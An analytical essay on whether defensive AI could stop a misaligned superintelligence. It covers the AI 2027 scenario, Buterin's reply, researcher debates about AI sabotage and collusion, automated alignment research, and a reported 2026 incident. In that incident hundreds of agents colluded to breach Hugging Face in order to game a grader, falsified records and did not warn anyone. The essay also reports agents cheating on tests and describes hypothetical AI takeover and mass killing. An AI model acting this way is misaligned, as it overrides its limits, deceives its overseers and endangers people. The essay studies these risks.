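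The defender would have some advantages, including legal sources of money, public credibility and cooperation from the authorities. Governments could also give it wider powers, though they would then have to trust it more. But as otto.barten and Martin point out, an AI that faithfully obeys its owner is no protection if the owner wants it to take over.

### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

The fullest debate about defensive AI concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with the blogger Scott Alexander and others in April 2025. In its darker ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival and wrongly believes it has aligned its AI. The American and Chinese systems make a deal, and a joint successor, Consensus-1, takes control. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with engineered diseases that have spread unnoticed,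 and drones hunt down the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. He sets aside whether superintelligence would come so soon and whether it would be misaligned. The scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that a world that can do this could also build far better defences than today's. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

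Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant testing threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in an unprotected population, so even measles would stop spreading or barely keep going. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar genetic material would also make it hard for a silent disease to reach everyone unnoticed. The factors are rough, and they multiply only if each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. Buterin concedes that these defences wouldn't stop mosquito-sized drones, but he doubts that such drones could kill everyone suddenly.

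He thinks a high chance that a biological attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he doesn't claim that people would win a biological war against AI. His argument seems right for an AI that expects to do well without attacking, but it may not hold for one that expects its makers to replace it. otto.barten and Martin quote the philosopher Toby Ord's point that such a system may have to rebel as soon as it has any chance of winning. An early rebellion would at least be easier to defeat.

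The biological defences would be useless if Consensus-1 ran every police force, hacked the defences or persuaded people not to bother with them. Buterin thinks control of the police is a political choice, and that governments could choose locally developed and open-source systems over a single supplier. He expects that developers will eventually use AI to find nearly every security flaw in a program before they release it, at least in software that keeps people alive. He adds that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI couldn't write secure code, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

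He wants people to have personal AI systems that run on their own devices and act in their interests, as a defense against persuasion by other AIs. A slightly weaker AI could help its owner see through a stronger AI's arguments. Equipping everyone would take too long on the scenario's timetable, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions.

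Buterin still wants to slow the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on advanced hardware. If defence fails mainly when one developer gets far ahead, helping a well-meaning company win the race could increase the danger by leaving nobody able to resist its AI if that AI is misaligned.

### Who would build the defences?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed with the essay that slower progress would leave more room for defence, that hostility to open-source AI carries risks, and that people need alternatives to a single dominant AI. He also accepted that a friendly AI of similar ability could foil any particular attack by preparing for it. His main objection was that there might be no such AI. In his scenario, the first superintelligences are misaligned and use their lead to merge with rivals or drive them out of business. This leaves only misaligned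 systems to build the filters and secure computers that are meant to protect people.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. If one defence stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to develop it, or develop a poor version. He thought having many companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

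This is a good answer to Buterin's remark about secure code. A hundred million superintelligent copies may be able to write flawless software, but they might not write it for people they planned to overthrow.

The researcher Tom Davidson thought people might catch the sabotage. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the staff could train it to stop. Davidson doubted the company would go to so much trouble.

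Kokotajlo doubted that it would work even if they did, and gave OpenAI as an analogy. If outside experts listed the ten best ways for OpenAI to avoid gaining unaccountable power, the company would probably be doing few of them. People can't agree on whether that is sinister or just a difference of opinion, so little happens. A misaligned AI could likewise fund an impressive range of defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, replied that a whole company has much more power over its AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this but expected most of the staff to trust the AI.

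Companies could test Davidson's idea now. They could train some models to conceal a particular good idea, mix those models' lists of projects with lists from ordinary models, and see whether experts can tell which lists are which. If experts fail with today's models, they are unlikely to succeed with more intelligent ones. Success would be less conclusive, because a superintelligence might hide its sabotage better.

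Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't read Buterin's essay, raised a problem that can arise without sabotage. Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. If defensive AI will keep ahead of harmful AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of these delusions, and why did nobody build it beforehand?

One example can't establish a rule, and defenders did get Anthropic's flaw-finding model before most attackers had anything similar. But Yudkowsky's question fits the history of lead, smoke and CFCs, where the large remedies came after the harm. A fair test would record, for each danger AI companies have already named in their published risk assessments, whether a working defence was in wide use before the first serious case.

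### How much does a six-month lead matter?

Suppose one company builds a trustworthy superintelligence six months after a misaligned one appears. Kokotajlo fears that the friendly AI would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI safe to delay a company by more than that. Davidson thought a six-month delay would be fine, because a takeover and the spread of physical defences would both take years. If he is right, one company that solved alignment could do a lot of good even if it came second, which is a reason not to merge all the companies into one project.

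A six-month delay puts the defender at a greater disadvantage when AI improves faster. If AI's abilities double every T months, a system that is L months behind is weaker by a factor of 2^(L/T). AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every four to five months. At that rate, a defender six months behind could complete tasks about 40% as long as the attacker could. If AI took over AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, the same delay would leave the defender behind by a factor of 64.

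An attacker with 64 times the planning ability couldn't build a factory 64 times faster, because concrete still has to set and trucks still have to deliver the machines. This supports Davidson. But hacking and persuasion don't require new factories, and an AI that gained control of a government could use the factories that already exist.

The defender is in time only if its delay (L) plus the time needed to install the defences (D) is less than the time the attacker needs (A), or L + D < A. A defender that starts six months late has two and a half years to install air filters and secure computers if a takeover needs three years, but no time if it needs six months. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about A, which nobody can observe safely. Governments could at least measure D by timing how long it takes to replace the software in a power grid or fit filters in a city's schools, and they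 could reduce it by starting now.

Even defences that work might not be enough. Kokotajlo imagines France's power grid withstanding every attempt to hack it, after which the AI Consensus-1 sends an army of robots built in American and Chinese factories. Buterin prefers making people hard to harm over hunting for dangerous systems, but Kokotajlo replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody could wear body armour all the time. For superintelligence, he thinks the most powerful systems at any given time have to be aligned, and he hopes for international regulation of AI development.

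Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, in which people stay safe even though OpenBrain trusts its misaligned AI. Buterin would have to say who builds each defence, with which AI, and in what year. A plausible story wouldn't prove that defence works, but if he couldn't write one, he would learn which step is missing.

### Would hostile AIs turn on each other?

If there were several misaligned superintelligences, people might survive by playing them off against each other. Finnveden thought the AIs would more likely cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make a deal with people instead. One AI could expose the others' plot in return for a reward. People could back their promise with courts and contracts, while AIs planning to lie and break the law would have less reason to believe each other.

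Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that people might offer one AI 80% of all future resources for help against two others. If the three AIs would otherwise share everything equally, and would certainly keep that bargain, each expects a third. If one AI's help would certainly defeat the plot, it does better by betraying the others when it thinks people are more than about 42% likely to hand over the promised share, since 42% of 80% is about a third.

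Finnveden doubted that people would make such a generous offer, or that they could tell which AI was telling the truth. Davidson replied that a much smaller offer would be enough if the AI valued extra resources less the more it had. Thane Ruthenis objected that a superintelligence has no reason to keep a promise to people who can't enforce it. This problem is serious if the AI becomes powerful enough to take what it wants, but less so if other strong systems can still hold it to the deal.

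Researchers can already study part of this question by giving two or more models a chance to cheat together and offering each one a reward for reporting the others. They could then measure how the rate of reporting changes with the size of the reward and with whether people have kept their word to the models in the past.

### Using AI to make AI safe

Every version of the defence needs a trustworthy AI, and some researchers hope AI can help produce one. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a programme called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The company gave them four years and promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team, long before anyone could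 tell whether the plan worked.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended a broader version of the idea in *AI for AI safety* (2025). AI can speed up research that makes AI more capable, but it can also speed up safety research and help people evaluate risks and enforce limits on development. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with these tasks but not yet able to overpower people. The plan fails if that period is very short, or if companies spend it making their systems more capable.

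Critics object that using AI for alignment research is circular, because people would have to trust an AI to do the research that tells them whether they can trust AI. Part of the answer is that the AI doing the research can be weaker than the one it helps to align. Another part is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, it is hard to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given 300-digit number, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair by multiplying them.

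How far this helps depends on the quality of the check. Let g be the share of an AI's proposed safety methods that really work, a the chance that a working method passes the check, and b the chance that a faulty one does. The share of approved methods that work is

ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

Suppose one alignment method in ten works, and a check passes 90% of the working ones. If it also passes 1% of the faulty ones, about 91% of approved methods work. If it passes 30% of the faulty ones, only 25% do. A misaligned AI could make this worse by designing faulty methods to pass. If they passed as often as the working ones, only 10% of approved methods would work, the same as with no check. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, thought that people's ability to evaluate alignment mattered more than whether they could build an aligned human-level AI.

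### The automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether AI models could help align themselves. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults in AI models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, devised training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. Each attempt got about half an hour on one chip, and each run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to train the small model on answers from a stronger one.

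The agents found a useful method for each of the ten faults. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The best methods also improved scores on tests the agents hadn't been working towards, and helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and for all seven the agents' best method did better than the best human idea, usually within a working day. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, and the researchers $150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

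The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether one compares averages or best methods. In Anthropic's figures for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, and the six researchers who worked on deception closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

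The fixes also lowered the small models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as not degrading capabilities. These methods passed because the sample of questions was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points, though a customer might well notice a drop of that size.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In 60 hours it raised the model's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. This gives some hope that a weaker AI can align a stronger one. But the two models are almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of ability, and Sonnet 5 was working to raise Opus 4.8's score on the same kind of audit that produced the final figure.

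A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result. However, the monitor that approved the agents' code and the one that confirmed the cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents did. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

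These results are good evidence that AI can help fix faults that people already know how to measure. They are much weaker evidence about hidden goals or unnoticed faults, which have no score to improve. Those faults matter most in a superintelligence, and the check in the formula above may work poorly on them. To test this, researchers could plant subtle errors in AI-written alignment research that has no simple score, and measure how many of them human and AI reviewers catch. They should also repeat the August test with models they have secretly trained to sabotage the work.

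### Separate agents that joined forces

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far on whether AI systems will act independently of one another when their makers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test that each was supposed to work on alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next.

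Many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store. They turned the store into a message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated grader would check how they had found them. About 700 agents then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked.

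Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions. They joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others. About 7% of the agents whose records the investigators examined had falsified part of those records, though only in small trials. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website, reports that METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried to warn a human, and quotes the reasoning of the three that considered it.

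This is a problem for plans to make AI safe by having many copies watch each other. Suppose ten guards each have a 10% chance of joining a plot. The chance that all ten join is one in ten billion if they decide independently, but 10% if they are copies that always decide alike. The agents in the attack were not independent, even though they were kept in separate computers. About 95% of them were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

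The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and many had impossible tasks, so the figure of 700 out of 1,200 does not mean that most AI agents would join an attack. But of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, more than 90% joined it. None of them had been assigned to guard anything, and OpenAI had trained its agents to work with others in some settings, which may have made them more likely to accept requests. The attack also can't show whether models from different companies would collude. They might be more independent, though Demski's point about similar methods and data is a reason to doubt it. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents can produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

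The investigators had to rely on one of the models they were investigating, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of their analysis because they had six days at OpenAI and far too many records to read. It made errors and often accepted the attackers' point of view too readily. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change. Using another company's model for at least part of the work would have been an obvious precaution.

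Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That can't be measured, but the agents had organised a large project that their makers had tried to prevent. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It promised stricter isolation and closer monitoring of its agents' reasoning, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. That monitoring might work with current models, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning even while they looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions.

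The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training caused such behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A controlled experiment could test whether AI guards act independently of AI attackers. Researchers would assign some agents to guard a simulated network and let other agents invite them to join an attack on it. In some trials the guards would be copies of the attackers, in others a different model from the same company or a rival company's model. If guards from rival companies reliably refused and raised the alarm, the experiment would give LeCun's argument some support. If they joined in about as often as the copies did, adding more AI guards would provide little protection.
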